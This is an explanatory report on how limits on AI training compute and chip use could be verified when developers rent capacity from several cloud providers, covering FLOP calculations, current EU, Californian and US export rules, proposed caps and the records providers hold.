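# Verifying limits on AI compute and chip use across several cloud providers

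## What does a compute limit across several providers count?

In the regulation of artificial intelligence (AI), compute means the amount of computation used to build or run a model. The usual unit is the floating-point operation (FLOP), a single addition or multiplication of numbers that can have a fractional part. A compute limit sets a figure above which a developer must report, test or stop. Such a limit is fairly easy to check when a firm trains its models on its own machines at one site. But the largest developers now rent chips from several companies at once, lease others and in some cases also own data centres, so an outsider checking the limit has to add up the records of several firms.

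*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) argues that compute is worth counting because models trained with more of it tend to be more capable, and so potentially more dangerous, and because developers can estimate the amount before training starts. Outside parties, such as chip suppliers, can verify it without learning trade secrets. But the paper calls compute a crude proxy for risk, since better algorithms steadily reduce the compute needed for a given level of ability.

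### Chips, capacity and compute

AI chips are processors that carry out many simple operations in parallel. Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs) are the most common; Google has TPUs and Amazon has Trainium. Developers use these chips mainly for training and inference. In training, a model processes large amounts of data while software adjusts its parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour. Inference is running the finished model, for instance to answer a user's question. Research adds a good deal more work, such as trial runs that never lead to a product.

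Much confusion comes from using one word for a quantity and for a rate. Compute is the quantity, a total number of operations. Computing capacity is the rate, in FLOP per second, at which a set of chips can perform them. Heim and Koessler give the example of one Nvidia A100, an older chip with a peak of 312 trillion FLOP per second, which in a week at that rate performs 1.9 × 10²⁰ FLOP. Real workloads don't reach the peak, because chips spend part of their time waiting for data from memory or from each other. The share of the peak that a workload achieves is its utilisation, and with that term added the basic formula is:

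compute = number of chips × peak rate × utilisation × time in seconds

At 40% utilisation, the A100 performs about 7.5 × 10¹⁹ FLOP in a week. For a site with several types of chip, the total is the sum of the formula's results for each type. The peak rate also depends on the precision of the numbers. An Nvidia H100 reaches 1,979 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers and about half that on 16-bit ones, so two honest firms can report different peaks for the same chip unless the rule specifies which number format to use.

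To compare fleets with different chips, analysts often convert capacity into H100-equivalents. In *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026), the research group Epoch AI divides each chip's peak 8-bit rate by the H100's and multiplies by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 has about 2.3 times the H100's rate, so a million of them make about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. This measures only capacity, so an idle fleet has as many H100-equivalents as an identical fleet that runs day and night.

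### Where developers' chips are

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) has the best public figures on who uses the chips, rather than who owns them. The figures cover five American developers at the end of 2025. The last column draws on Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) and its newsletter *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026).

| Developer | Capacity in use, December 2025 (H100-equivalents, median) | 90% interval | Main sources of capacity |
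|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 | Rents from Microsoft, Oracle, CoreWeave |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 | Share of Google's fleet |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 | Rents from Amazon, Google |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 | Share of Meta's fleet, possibly some rented capacity |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 | Mostly its own data centres in Memphis |

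The lists of suppliers have since grown. Anthropic's IPO prospectus discloses capacity deals with Google, Amazon, SpaceXAI, Microsoft, Nscale and Lambda, as well as TPU leases from Broadcom and a supply agreement with AMD, according to Tom's Hardware in *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. Some of that capacity won't arrive until 2027 or later. OpenAI added Google in 2025, Amazon in February 2026 and TensorWave in November. TensorWave will provide 457MW over six years, according to Dina (2026) in *TensorWave will supply OpenAI with 457MW of AMD-powered AI capacity*.

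A provider's total is weak evidence of how much compute any one customer uses. About half of Google's machine-learning capacity in 2025 went to Google Cloud, which serves outside customers as well as businesses that use Google's own models. Epoch AI estimates that DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, used 46% of the company's working fleet, with an interval of 32% to 67%. CoreWeave, a specialist cloud company, named OpenAI, Cohere, Perplexity and the trading firm Jane Street among its customers in its third-quarter results (CoreWeave, 2026). Providers also rent from one another. Google sells capacity to Anthropic, and it has agreed to pay SpaceX $920 million a month for the use of data centres (Moon, *Google will pay SpaceX $920 million a month*, 2026). SpaceX also rents to Anthropic.

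The word "provider" has to cover more than cloud companies. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) also counts firms that supply computing power mainly to themselves, as Meta does. If the definition left these firms out, a developer could escape a rule by classing its use as internal.

### A developer with three providers

Suppose a developer uses chips at three providers for 90 days, or 7,776,000 seconds. Each chip has a peak rate of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, roughly that of an H100 at 16-bit precision, and utilisation is 40% throughout.

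| Provider | Chips | Capacity (FLOP per second) | Compute in 90 days (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20,000 | 2.0 × 10¹⁹ | 6.2 × 10²⁵ |
| B | 12,000 | 1.2 × 10¹⁹ | 3.7 × 10²⁵ |
| C | 8,000 | 0.8 × 10¹⁹ | 2.5 × 10²⁵ |
| Total | 40,000 | 4.0 × 10¹⁹ | 1.24 × 10²⁶ |

If the limit is 10²⁶ FLOP, a figure that American and European rule-makers have both considered, the developer's total passes it on the 73rd day. None of the three providers sees its customer come near the limit. Provider A, the largest, would have to run its 20,000 chips for about 145 days to reach it.

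The margin is small. If utilisation was actually 32%, the total is 9.95 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which puts the developer just inside the limit. Leaving provider C out of the sum has the same effect.

### Adding up, sharing and trading

People use "pooling" for three different arrangements, and the records each one needs are different.

Aggregation adds up one developer's use at several providers, as in the table. This makes the count complete without changing what the developer is allowed to do. The developer may well prefer that its use not be added up.

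Pooling in the stricter sense lets several firms comply jointly. For example, a developer and a partner firm that each face a limit of 10²⁶ FLOP could choose to share a limit of 2 × 10²⁶ instead. If the developer uses 1.24 × 10²⁶ and the partner uses 0.6 × 10²⁶, their total is 1.84 × 10²⁶, so they comply jointly even though the developer alone would not. Someone must then decide who belongs to the group and who is responsible if the total exceeds the shared limit.

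An allowance is a right to use a stated amount of compute in a stated period, and trading lets one firm transfer its unused allowance to another. Our developer could keep its separate limit and buy 0.25 × 10²⁶ FLOP of allowance from a firm with some unused, whose own limit would drop to 0.75 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The firms need no other connection, but an official registry has to record the transfer, or both might use the same allowance.

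Sharing and trading compute allowances both require adding up use across providers. If the registry omits a seller's use at a second provider, the seller can sell an allowance that it has already used up.

### Thresholds, caps and shares

Limits also differ in what they restrict. A threshold is a level of compute that a developer may exceed, but doing so triggers duties. The European Union's AI Act, for example, presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk once its training compute exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP. Heim and Koessler think compute figures should be used this way, as a first filter to pick out models for closer study. The results of that study would then determine which precautions are necessary. If a crossing goes undetected, a report is missing, but the developer can still file it late.

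Timing matters much more for a cap on compute, which is a level that the developer may not exceed. In the example, an auditor who adds up the records at the end of the 90 days discovers the breach more than two weeks after it happened, and nobody can undo the training.

A capacity cap limits the number and power of the chips a firm has available, whether or not it runs them. Ignoring utilisation and time makes the cap easier to check but blunter, since 40,000 idle chips count in full. Current US export controls contain a capacity limit of sorts. According to *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (National Law Review, 2026), suppliers need a licence for advanced chips if they know that the destination data centre gives a company with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, or in certain other countries, access to more than 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP).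 A chip's TPP is its peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it processes. An H100 has a TPP of about 15,800, so the threshold is about 760 H100s. The limit adds up capacity across linked data centres, though not necessarily across unrelated providers.

The fourth kind of limit is a required share of use. A rule might require a developer to devote at least 20% of its compute to safety testing. Because this is a ratio, a dishonest developer has reason to hide chips that do other work. Suppose that only 6,000 of the 40,000 chips do safety testing. The true share is 15%, but if provider B's 12,000 chips, all busy with other work, are left out of the records, the share appears to be 21%. A checker who verified only the safety work would find nothing wrong. An American rule of January 2025 set a share based on where chips were located, not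 how they were used. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025) describes its requirement that certain approved companies keep at least 75% of their controlled advanced chips in the United States and allied countries. The government rescinded the rule in November 2026 without having enforced it.

### Which chips, whose use, how much, and for what?

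Whatever kind of limit applies, a check has to answer these four questions, and current practice makes each of them awkward.

A list of chips based on cloud contracts would be incomplete. Anthropic has begun to lease computing capacity in data centres where other firms provide the land, the power and the day-to-day operation, according to UA.News' *Anthropic commits to spend up to $567 billion on computing capacity*. Tom's Hardware reported in *OpenAI couldn’t finance its data centers* that the energy company SB Energy is to build and operate a large campus in Milam County, Texas, while OpenAI controls the design, including how chips are grouped and connected. A rule has to specify which of these firms must report the chips. It also has to require more than the number of chips, because chips differ in computing power. Colossus 1, the Memphis data centre that SpaceX rents to Anthropic, holds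 more than 220,000 Nvidia processors of at least three types, according to Çakmak (2026) in *SpaceX to give Anthropic access to Colossus AI data center*. The newest of the three, the GB200, is equivalent to about two and a half H100s.

Neither the location nor the ownership of chips determines whose use to count, and even the contract is sometimes open to argument. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) estimates that the United States hosts about three-quarters of the world's AI supercomputer performance, but many of those machines are open to customers elsewhere through the cloud. Amazon, Google and Microsoft also sell their own customers access to models from Anthropic or OpenAI, which run on the cloud company's chips. Epoch AI reckons that including or excluding this work shifts its estimates for the two developers by around 10 to 25%. It follows each firm's accounts, in which Anthropic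 pays for this compute but OpenAI, before 2026, did not pay for Microsoft's. That is sensible for an estimate, but as a legal rule it would allow two developers with identical use to report different totals because their contracts differ.

Outside estimates of how much compute is used are much too imprecise to enforce a limit. OpenAI has published the electrical power of the data centres it uses, which is more than its rivals have done, but the upper end of Epoch AI's interval for its computing capacity is still about 1.7 times the lower end. That interval doesn't include the uncertainty about utilisation. Providers know more, because, as Heim and colleagues point out, they already keep billing data and basic technical data on how customers use their hardware. Heim and colleagues argue that this data would probably be enough to work out how much compute a job consumed and whether it was training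 or inference.

The purpose is perhaps the hardest of the four to establish, because developers move chips freely between purposes. Anthropic told investors that it runs its compute as "a single, shared resource across all workloads", and it doesn't disclose how it divides that compute. Tom's Hardware calculated from the spending figures that serving customers took at most 27% of the total in the first half of 2026, and that training, research and internal use took at least 66%. OpenAI's split in 2025 was closer to half and half. In the three-provider example, the use of provider C's 8,000 chips determines whether the developer exceeds the limit, but C's bill for the 90 days could be the same either way. If the chips answer users' questions, the developer's training compute is 9.95 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is under the limit, but if they train the same model as the chips at A and B, it is 1.24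 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which is over the limit.

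## Which limits exist or have been proposed?

Few limits on AI compute are law, and none in force applies to a developer's total use. Each covers something narrower, such as one model or the chips a data centre makes available to certain customers, so the records a checker needs depend on the limit.

| Limit | What it adds up | Level | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Compute for training one model | 10²⁵ FLOP | In force, triggers duties |
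| California's SB 53 | Compute for training and modifying one model | 10²⁶ operations | In force, triggers duties |
| US remote-access rule | Capacity available to companies from restricted countries at one data centre or several linked ones | 12,000,000 TPP | In force, open for comment |
| US reading of a 2023 export control | One restricted customer's share of a data centre's compute | 50% | In force, according to the government |
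| Nvidia's condition for data centre operators | Chinese companies' share of an operator's business | 49% | Private condition |
| US licence policy for chip sales to China | Shipments to China relative to equivalent US shipments | 50% | In force |
| AI Futures Project | One developer's compute, by purpose | At least 70% external inference, 25% safety research | Proposal |
| Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty | Compute for training one model, and chips in one cluster | 10²⁴ FLOP, 16 H100-equivalents | Proposal |

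### Thresholds for a single model

The EU's AI Act counts the cumulative compute used to train a model. This includes pre-training, in which the model learns from a very large body of data, later fine-tuning on smaller sets, and the generation of synthetic data, which is training material produced by a model. A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of passing 10²⁵ FLOP, or of learning that it will. It must then evaluate the model, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft, though it may argue to the Commission that the model poses no systemic risk. The Act calls such a developer a "provider", whether or not it owns the chips. These duties began on 2 August 2025, and the Act set 2 August 2026 as the date from which the Commission could enforce them with fines.

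California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026. Its threshold is 10²⁶ operations, including the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) or other material modification. Developers above the threshold must publish a report on each new model they release and tell the state about critical safety incidents. If a developer and its affiliates together have annual revenue above $500 million, it must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks.

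If the developer in the three-provider example trains one model on all 40,000 chips, it passes the European threshold on the eighth day, about two months before the Californian one. If provider C's chips instead generate synthetic data for the model while A's and B's train it, the European count still includes all three providers. The Californian definition doesn't mention synthetic data, so the developer could argue that only the work at A and B counts, which would keep the total just under the Californian threshold.

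Under both laws, the developer does this calculation itself, and neither law requires cloud companies to report what a customer used. An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have required operators of large computing clusters to check the identity of any customer buying enough compute to train a covered model, but the governor vetoed it in 2024.

A limit on each model also leaves out most of the compute that developers spend on research. Epoch AI has estimated that final training runs used 9.6% of research compute at OpenAI, 22.6% at the Chinese firm MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai, which is also Chinese.

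If the developer in the example used its whole 1.24 × 10²⁶ FLOP for research and divided it as OpenAI did, the final run would take only 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. That is slightly above the European threshold and about an eighth of the Californian one. A cap of 10²⁶ FLOP per run wouldn't constrain this developer, although its research as a whole exceeds that figure. Under the European definition, some of the remaining compute, such as that used to generate synthetic data, might count towards the model, but experiments on separate small models probably wouldn't. A rule meant to slow research would have to count those experiments too. They are also the easiest jobs for a developer to spread over several providers, because they don't depend on one another.

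### The American limit on rented capacity

The United States instead limits the computing capacity that certain customers can access. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, released an interim final rule, "Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors", on 16 November 2026. An interim final rule takes effect before the agency has considered public comments. This one took effect on 19 November, with comments open until 19 January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

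Chinese companies could not lawfully buy the most advanced American chips, but they could apparently rent time on them elsewhere. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) reports that Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became top-ten importers of AI chips as data centres there served customers in China. According to BIS (2026), the new rule is meant to stop companies from getting round existing restrictions through data centres in third countries.

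The licence requirement starts at 12,000,000 TPP and covers capacity that a data centre provides or will provide to restricted companies. The restricted countries are Macau and those under an American arms embargo, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. An exporter counts as knowing about such customers if it is aware of a high probability that the data centre serves or will serve them. BIS decides on licences case by case.

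#### Converting TPP into chips and compute

National Law Review worked out how much of each type of hardware it takes to exceed the limit.

| Hardware | TPP per unit | Units needed to exceed the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 758 |
| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | 574 |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 334 |
| Nvidia B300 | 54,000 | 223 |
| Rack of 72 B200s (GB200 NVL72) | 2,592,000 | 5 |
| Rack of 72 B300s (GB300 NVL72) | 3,888,000 | 4 |

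To compare the limit with a training threshold, TPP has to become FLOP. Because TPP multiplies speed by bit length, dividing it by 16 gives the peak rate on 16-bit numbers, in trillions of operations per second. For an H100 fleet exactly at the limit:

12,000,000 ÷ 16 = 750,000 trillion FLOP per second, or 7.5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per second

7.5 × 10¹⁷ × 0.4 utilisation × 31,536,000 seconds ≈ 9.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP in a year

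A restricted company could therefore rent just under the limit for a year and train a model slightly below the European threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. If it trained with 8-bit numbers at the same utilisation, it would get twice as many operations per second and pass the threshold in a little over six months.

The conversion works better for some chips than for others. The B300's TPP is 50% higher than the B200's because it is faster on 4-bit numbers, but the two chips run 16-bit work at about the same speed. A fleet of B300s at the limit would therefore perform only about 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP a year in 16-bit training. A TPP limit is simple to apply to a list of chips, but the amount of training it allows varies somewhat with the chips on the list.

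The limit also doesn't account for how long customers rent chips, which heavily affects how much AI development it allows. As worded, access to 800 H100s for a weekend exceeds the limit, though at 40% utilisation it provides only about 5.5 × 10²² FLOP. Access to 700 H100s for three years is under the limit and, at the same utilisation, provides 2.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, nearly 500 times as much.

#### When are data centres linked?

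Capacity counts towards the limit if it is in one data centre or in several "linked" ones. Morrison Foerster describes linked data centres as facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. The link can be digital, so the sites don't need a dedicated cable between them. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), the test is whether the sites operate as a single pooled resource.

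This stops the simplest form of compute structuring. For example, a cloud company needs a licence if it serves a Chinese customer with 400 H100s in Malaysia and another 400 in Thailand and manages both sites as one system, because the 800 chips together provide about 12.7 million TPP.

The rule is much less clear when the sites belong to unrelated providers. Suppose a Chinese company rents 700 H100s from each of three firms that share no systems. Each firm supplies about 11.1 million TPP, which is under the limit, but the customer has 33.2 million in total, nearly three times the limit. The rule refers to one data centre or linked data centres, so as worded it does not count the three amounts together. That might change if the customer ran one training job across all three sites, since they would then share a workload. But the providers might not know about each other, and it is debatable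 whether a customer's own software can "link" facilities whose operators have no connection. Morrison Foerster calls the aggregation mechanics a key issue on which industry should consider commenting.

Lawyers also disagree about whether the limit applies to customers combined or separately. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) uses the plural, reading the rule as counting the access that restricted companies receive at a data centre. Three unrelated Chinese start-ups with 300 H100s each at the same site would then exceed the limit together. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) states the limit for "a" restricted company and advises data centres to track compute for each customer group across linked sites. Under this reading, each start-up would be well below the limit. For a provider with many small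 customers, this disagreement may matter more than the definition of a link.

The rescinded American rule of January 2025 let a recipient import up to 26,900,000 TPP of advanced chips per calendar year without an individual licence. According to Mondaq, the number of shipments didn't matter as long as the recipient stayed within that volume. The limit added up purchases from several sellers, which the new rule doesn't clearly do for rentals from several providers. But the old limit applied only to buyers of chips, so it would not have caught a customer who only rented them.

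#### What must sellers and data centres find out?

The rule relies on two levels of know-your-customer checks. A chip seller has to obtain evidence of how the data centre screens its own customers, including whether anyone in a restricted country owns or controls them, directly or indirectly. If the data centre doesn't supply enough information, the law presumes that the seller knows of a prohibited use unless the seller resolves the doubt before shipping. National Law Review reports that BIS wants the ownership check to stop companies from using restructurings or spin-offs to avoid the rule.

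The checks go beyond ownership. A data centre in Singapore might rent chips to a local firm with no Chinese owner, which then trains models for a Chinese company. Holland & Knight notes that the rule covers this too, so a seller has to consider what its customer's customer does with the chips and for whom.

The duties continue after the sale. If a data centre starts serving a restricted company above the limit, BIS treats the change of use as a new transfer that requires permission, even if the chips' current owner was not involved in importing them. Data centres that were already providing "significant" compute to such companies when the rule appeared have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence.

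These checks should produce good records of who a customer is, but they do less to establish how much the customer uses in total. Katten's list of compliance duties doesn't include asking customers what they rent from other providers, and a seller that carried out every check on it could still supply one of the three firms in the example above without discovering the other two.

Some capacity doesn't count toward the limit. According to National Law Review, the restriction applies to exports, so by its terms it doesn't cover chips in data centres inside the United States. Most of the world's AI supercomputer performance is there. A restricted company that rents 700 H100s in Malaysia and 5,000 in Texas would be under the limit. Data centres that serve only commercial recommender systems, which rank or suggest products and content, are exempt if the exporter reports the arrangement to BIS.

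Other parts of the rule may help with counting chips across sellers. Exports of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need a licence unless the recipient's headquarters or ultimate parent is in the United States. Exporters must send BIS monthly reports on the exempt shipments, with detailed product information. BIS will then have a record of chips from different sellers, but not of who uses them. Malaysia's trade minister has said that data centres there will have to disclose their GPU imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

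#### Can the government regulate rented compute?

The rule may not survive in its present form. WilmerHale points out that BIS had previously advised that export controls did not cover providing computing capacity, because the provider ships nothing to the user. BIS had also supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would give it authority over such services, but Congress hasn't passed the bill. WilmerHale concludes that it is unclear whether BIS has the legal power to impose every part of the rule.

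If a court agreed with the doubters, controls on the sale of chips would probably be easier to defend legally than controls on their later use. That would seriously weaken verification, because a data centre's customers change from month to month and a seller's check on the day of the sale would miss later ones.

### Shares of a supplier's business

BIS also says that a control from 2023 already restricts remote access. The control requires a licence for exports "for an entity" with headquarters or an ultimate parent in a restricted country. Holland & Knight reports that BIS reads this to include exports to a data centre where such an entity is the main remote user, with more than 50% of total compute. BIS has encouraged companies that read the control more narrowly to report themselves.

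Nvidia set a similar limit in November 2026, when it told data centre operators that at least 51% of their business must come from non-Chinese companies, according to the Tom's Hardware article *New US rules aim to close loophole, restrict Chinese firms' remote access*.

The two figures are almost identical but apply to different totals. BIS describes a single entity that uses more than half of the compute, so two unrelated Chinese companies with 30% each would appear to pass its test. Nvidia's condition covers Chinese customers as a group, so the same pair would fail. "Business" is also vaguer than "compute". If it means revenue, an operator that rents older chips to Chinese customers at low prices could give them well over half its chips while earning less than half its income from them.

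Neither limit restricts the total that one customer can rent. Suppose providers A, B and C in the running example each let the same Chinese company use 49% of their chips. The company gets 9,800 chips from A, 5,880 from B and 3,920 from C. That gives it 19,600 chips, about 26 times the limit in the November rule, without making it the main user at any of the three. An operator can also rent more chips to Chinese companies as it gains customers from elsewhere, because 49% of its business then amounts to more chips. A share limit keeps a data centre from working mainly for Chinese companies, but restricting what those companies can train would require an absolute limit added up across providers.

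The United States applies another ratio to chip sales to China. In January 2026, BIS began to consider licences for the Nvidia H200, the AMD MI325X and similar chips case by case, as its *News and Updates* (2026) page records. Applicants must certify, among other things, that aggregate shipments to China won't exceed 50% of equivalent shipments to US users, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026). Each licence also requires the seller to identify downstream users and prevent unauthorised remote access.

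This ratio is based on total shipments, so checking it requires sales records but no information about how the chips are used. However, if American sales of a chip double, the permitted Chinese sales double too, regardless of how many chips Chinese buyers already have. The Institute for Security and Technology also considers it structurally very difficult to verify what buyers inside China intend to do with the chips once they arrive.

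### Required shares of a developer's compute

In August 2026 the AI Futures Project, a research group that publishes forecasts about advanced AI, proposed a limit on how developers divide their compute. Developers would use at least 70% for external inference (running models for outside users) and at least 25% for transparent safety research. That would leave at most 5% for everything else, including most of the research that makes models more capable.

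The proposal would require large changes, since neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has recently spent close to 70% of its compute on serving customers. A developer could reach 70% by moving chips away from research, or by adding chips for customers without shrinking its research. The rule would therefore do less to slow the development of more capable models at a rapidly growing developer than at a stagnant one.

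In the three-provider example, 28,000 of the 40,000 chips would serve outside users, 10,000 would do safety research and 2,000 would be free for other work. Over 90 days, those 2,000 chips would perform 6.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP. If the developer rented another 2,000 chips from a fourth provider and left them out of its records, it could double its other work. Its reported shares would stay at 70% and 25%, and its true shares would fall only to 66.7% and 23.8%. A developer gains more from hiding a few chips when a rule leaves a smaller part free, so verifying a required share this strict takes a very complete list of providers.

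It also needs a reliable way to tell the purposes apart, which is hard even at one provider. For instance, a developer might use its own products to write code for its researchers. That inference is internal, but at the chip level it looks much the same as a customer's. The rules could also let several firms meet the shares as a group average, which would require the same classification at every firm in the group.

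### Caps in a treaty, and the objection from cheap research

Proposals for an international halt to the most dangerous AI development set much lower limits. In 2025, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns for such a halt, published a draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require supervision of those between 10²² and 10²⁴. Any chip cluster with more capacity than 16 H100s would have to be in a declared facility that inspectors can monitor.

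The limit on clusters helps enforce the limit on training. At 40% utilisation, 16 H100s need about 18 days to perform 10²² FLOP and roughly five years to perform 10²⁴, so a single undeclared cluster couldn't finish a banned run in a useful time. A hundred such clusters working together could perform 10²⁴ FLOP in 18 days, if their owner coordinated them well enough to keep utilisation at 40%. The treaty would therefore need a way to find groups of small clusters as well as large individual ones. By comparison, the developer with three providers would pass 10²⁴ FLOP in less than 18 hours.

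A fixed cap on training would do less good if researchers could keep improving algorithms with very little compute, because models trained under the cap would become more and more capable. Peter Barnett examined how likely this is in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025). He catalogued 36 pre-training innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. He estimated the total compute used to develop each one and the capacity of the hardware involved, then assessed which ones researchers could have developed under various caps.

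About half of the algorithmic innovations that Barnett studied would have been possible even if each project could use no more compute than it took to train GPT-2, a small language model from 2019. The result was similar for a hardware cap of eight H100s, which is a single server and about 1% of the capacity that the American rule of November 2026 allows. Barnett concluded that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

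This is a strong objection to relying on a cap alone, but the study also gives some reasons to expect a cap to have an effect. The cap would have blocked the other half of the innovations. The resources needed for innovations that took substantial resources doubled every year, so a fixed cap would block more of them over time. The catalogue also counts innovations without weighing how much each contributed, and it includes only ideas that worked. A laboratory also has to spend resources on ideas that fail, and it may need larger runs to find out which promising small-model results hold up at scale.

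Barnett also co-wrote the draft treaty, which responds to the problem by restricting certain kinds of AI research, however much compute they use. This makes the treaty less dependent on the cap but much harder to inspect. Adding up chips and operating hours across providers won't reveal what a small team is doing with one server, so inspectors would need evidence about the research itself, for example from interviews or whistleblowers.

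## How is compute use at one provider measured?

A cloud company can work out how much compute a training run used from its records of which chips it supplied and for how long. Its customer, the developer, can also work this out from the size of the model and how much data it processed. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) compare the two calculations in *Training Compute Thresholds – Key Considerations for the EU AI Act*, an external study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. They recommend that regulators rely mainly on the hardware records but ask developers for both figures.

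### One training run, two answers

The hardware-based method is the formula from the three-provider example: chips × peak rate × utilisation × time. The parameter-based method starts from the model instead:

compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A token is a word or part of a word. To process one, the model performs about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about twice as many, which brings the total to about six. The formula suits a dense transformer, a common type of language model that uses every parameter for every token. Mixture-of-experts models use only some of their parameters for each token, and only those count. If the developer trains on the same data several times, the tokens count each time, so Epoch AI's *Estimation* includes the number of passes as a separate factor.

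Suppose the developer trains a dense model with 7 billion parameters on 2 trillion tokens, and provider C's logs show that the job had 1,000 chips for three days.

Parameter-based: 6 × 7 × 10⁹ × 2 × 10¹² = 8.4 × 10²² FLOP

Hardware-based: 1,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 259,200 ≈ 1.04 × 10²³ FLOP

The hardware figure is 23% higher. Under the European Commission's (2025) guidelines on general-purpose models, a model that generates language normally counts as general-purpose above 10²³ FLOP. Only the hardware figure exceeds that threshold, so the model's legal classification depends on which method is used.

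Several things could explain the gap. Utilisation may have been 32% instead of the assumed 40%, or the chips may have run at 40% but spent about 14 of the 72 hours loading data, restarting after faults or waiting. The chips may also have done work that the short formula leaves out. Developers often discard intermediate results to save memory and compute them again later, and long texts add work because the model has to relate each token to many others. For Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, Erben and colleagues report 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP from the short formula and 4.06 × 10²⁵ from a detailed one, so the simplification matters little for that model.

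Gaps between the two methods are usually larger than that. Across 23 models with enough published information, the estimates differed by a factor of 1.4 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.68. The study proposes using the geometric mean, which is the square root of the two figures multiplied together. Its annex recommends the harmonic mean instead, but the two means are almost the same for gaps of this size. In the small case the geometric mean is 9.3 × 10²² FLOP, just under the Commission's threshold. Averaging stops a developer from choosing whichever method suits it, but it can also make the estimate less accurate. If low utilisation caused the gap, for example, the parameter-based figure was already correct.

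### Who holds the records?

Each term of the hardware formula has its own source, and the provider doesn't hold all of them.

| Term | Best record | Usual holder | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | Allocation logs | Provider | Mixed types, chips reserved but not used |
| Time | Allocation logs, bills | Provider | Idle hours, failed runs |
| Peak rate | Chip maker's data sheet, plus the number format | Data sheet is public, format known to developer | Wrong or mixed formats |
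| Utilisation | Training logs, chip telemetry, power meters | Developer, machine operator, data centre | Unknown, or measured in a different sense |

#### Chips and time

Allocation logs are the best starting point, because a provider has to track which machines it can't offer to anyone else. Bills are weaker evidence, because a customer who reserves 8,000 chips for a quarter may pay the same whether the chips are busy or idle.

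When a job uses more than one type of chip, the European Commission lets developers average the chips' peak rates, weighted by the number of each type. This works if all the chips run for the same time. For example, a job with 600 chips that peak at 10¹⁵ FLOP per second and 400 that peak at 2.5 × 10¹⁵ has a weighted average of 1.6 × 10¹⁵. If the faster chips ran for only half the period, multiplying the total chip-hours by that average would overstate the compute by 16%. Calculating the compute for each type separately avoids this error.

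Hardware faults make the logs longer but don't change the total compute much. In a cluster of 100,000 chips, hardware fails about every 30 minutes, so Erben and colleagues suggest that regulators accept averages for the whole cluster instead of a log for every chip. During the training of Llama 3, a chip failed about every three hours, which reduced utilisation by an estimated 1%. Runs that the developer abandons are a bigger problem, because their allocation logs look the same as those of successful runs and the provider may not know that the model was discarded.

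#### Number formats

The provider can look up a chip's peak rate, but it also needs to know which number format the job used. The European Commission counts every operation equally, whatever its precision. If providers A, B and C assume 16-bit numbers but the developer trains with 8-bit ones at the same utilisation, the true total is about 2.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, twice what the providers calculate.

Many jobs mix number formats, and when two jobs share a chip, standard monitoring can't separate their use of it. For such cases, Erben and colleagues recommend assuming the smallest format in use. That format has the highest peak rate, so the estimate errs on the side of overstating compute use.

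Software that counts operations can introduce another factor of two. Chips usually perform a multiplication and the following addition as one instruction. Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* points out that some software counts this instruction as one operation, while chip makers count it as two when they state peak rates. A rule has to specify which count to use.

#### Utilisation

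Language-model training typically achieves 20% to 60% of the chips' peak throughput. For the 40,000 chips in the three-provider example, that range gives 6.2 × 10²⁵ to 1.87 × 10²⁶ FLOP, so the total could be under or over the limit of 10²⁶.

Monitoring software displays the percentage of time a chip was active, so the figure is often no help in measuring compute use. A chip can be active 95% of the time and still perform only 40% of the operations it could.

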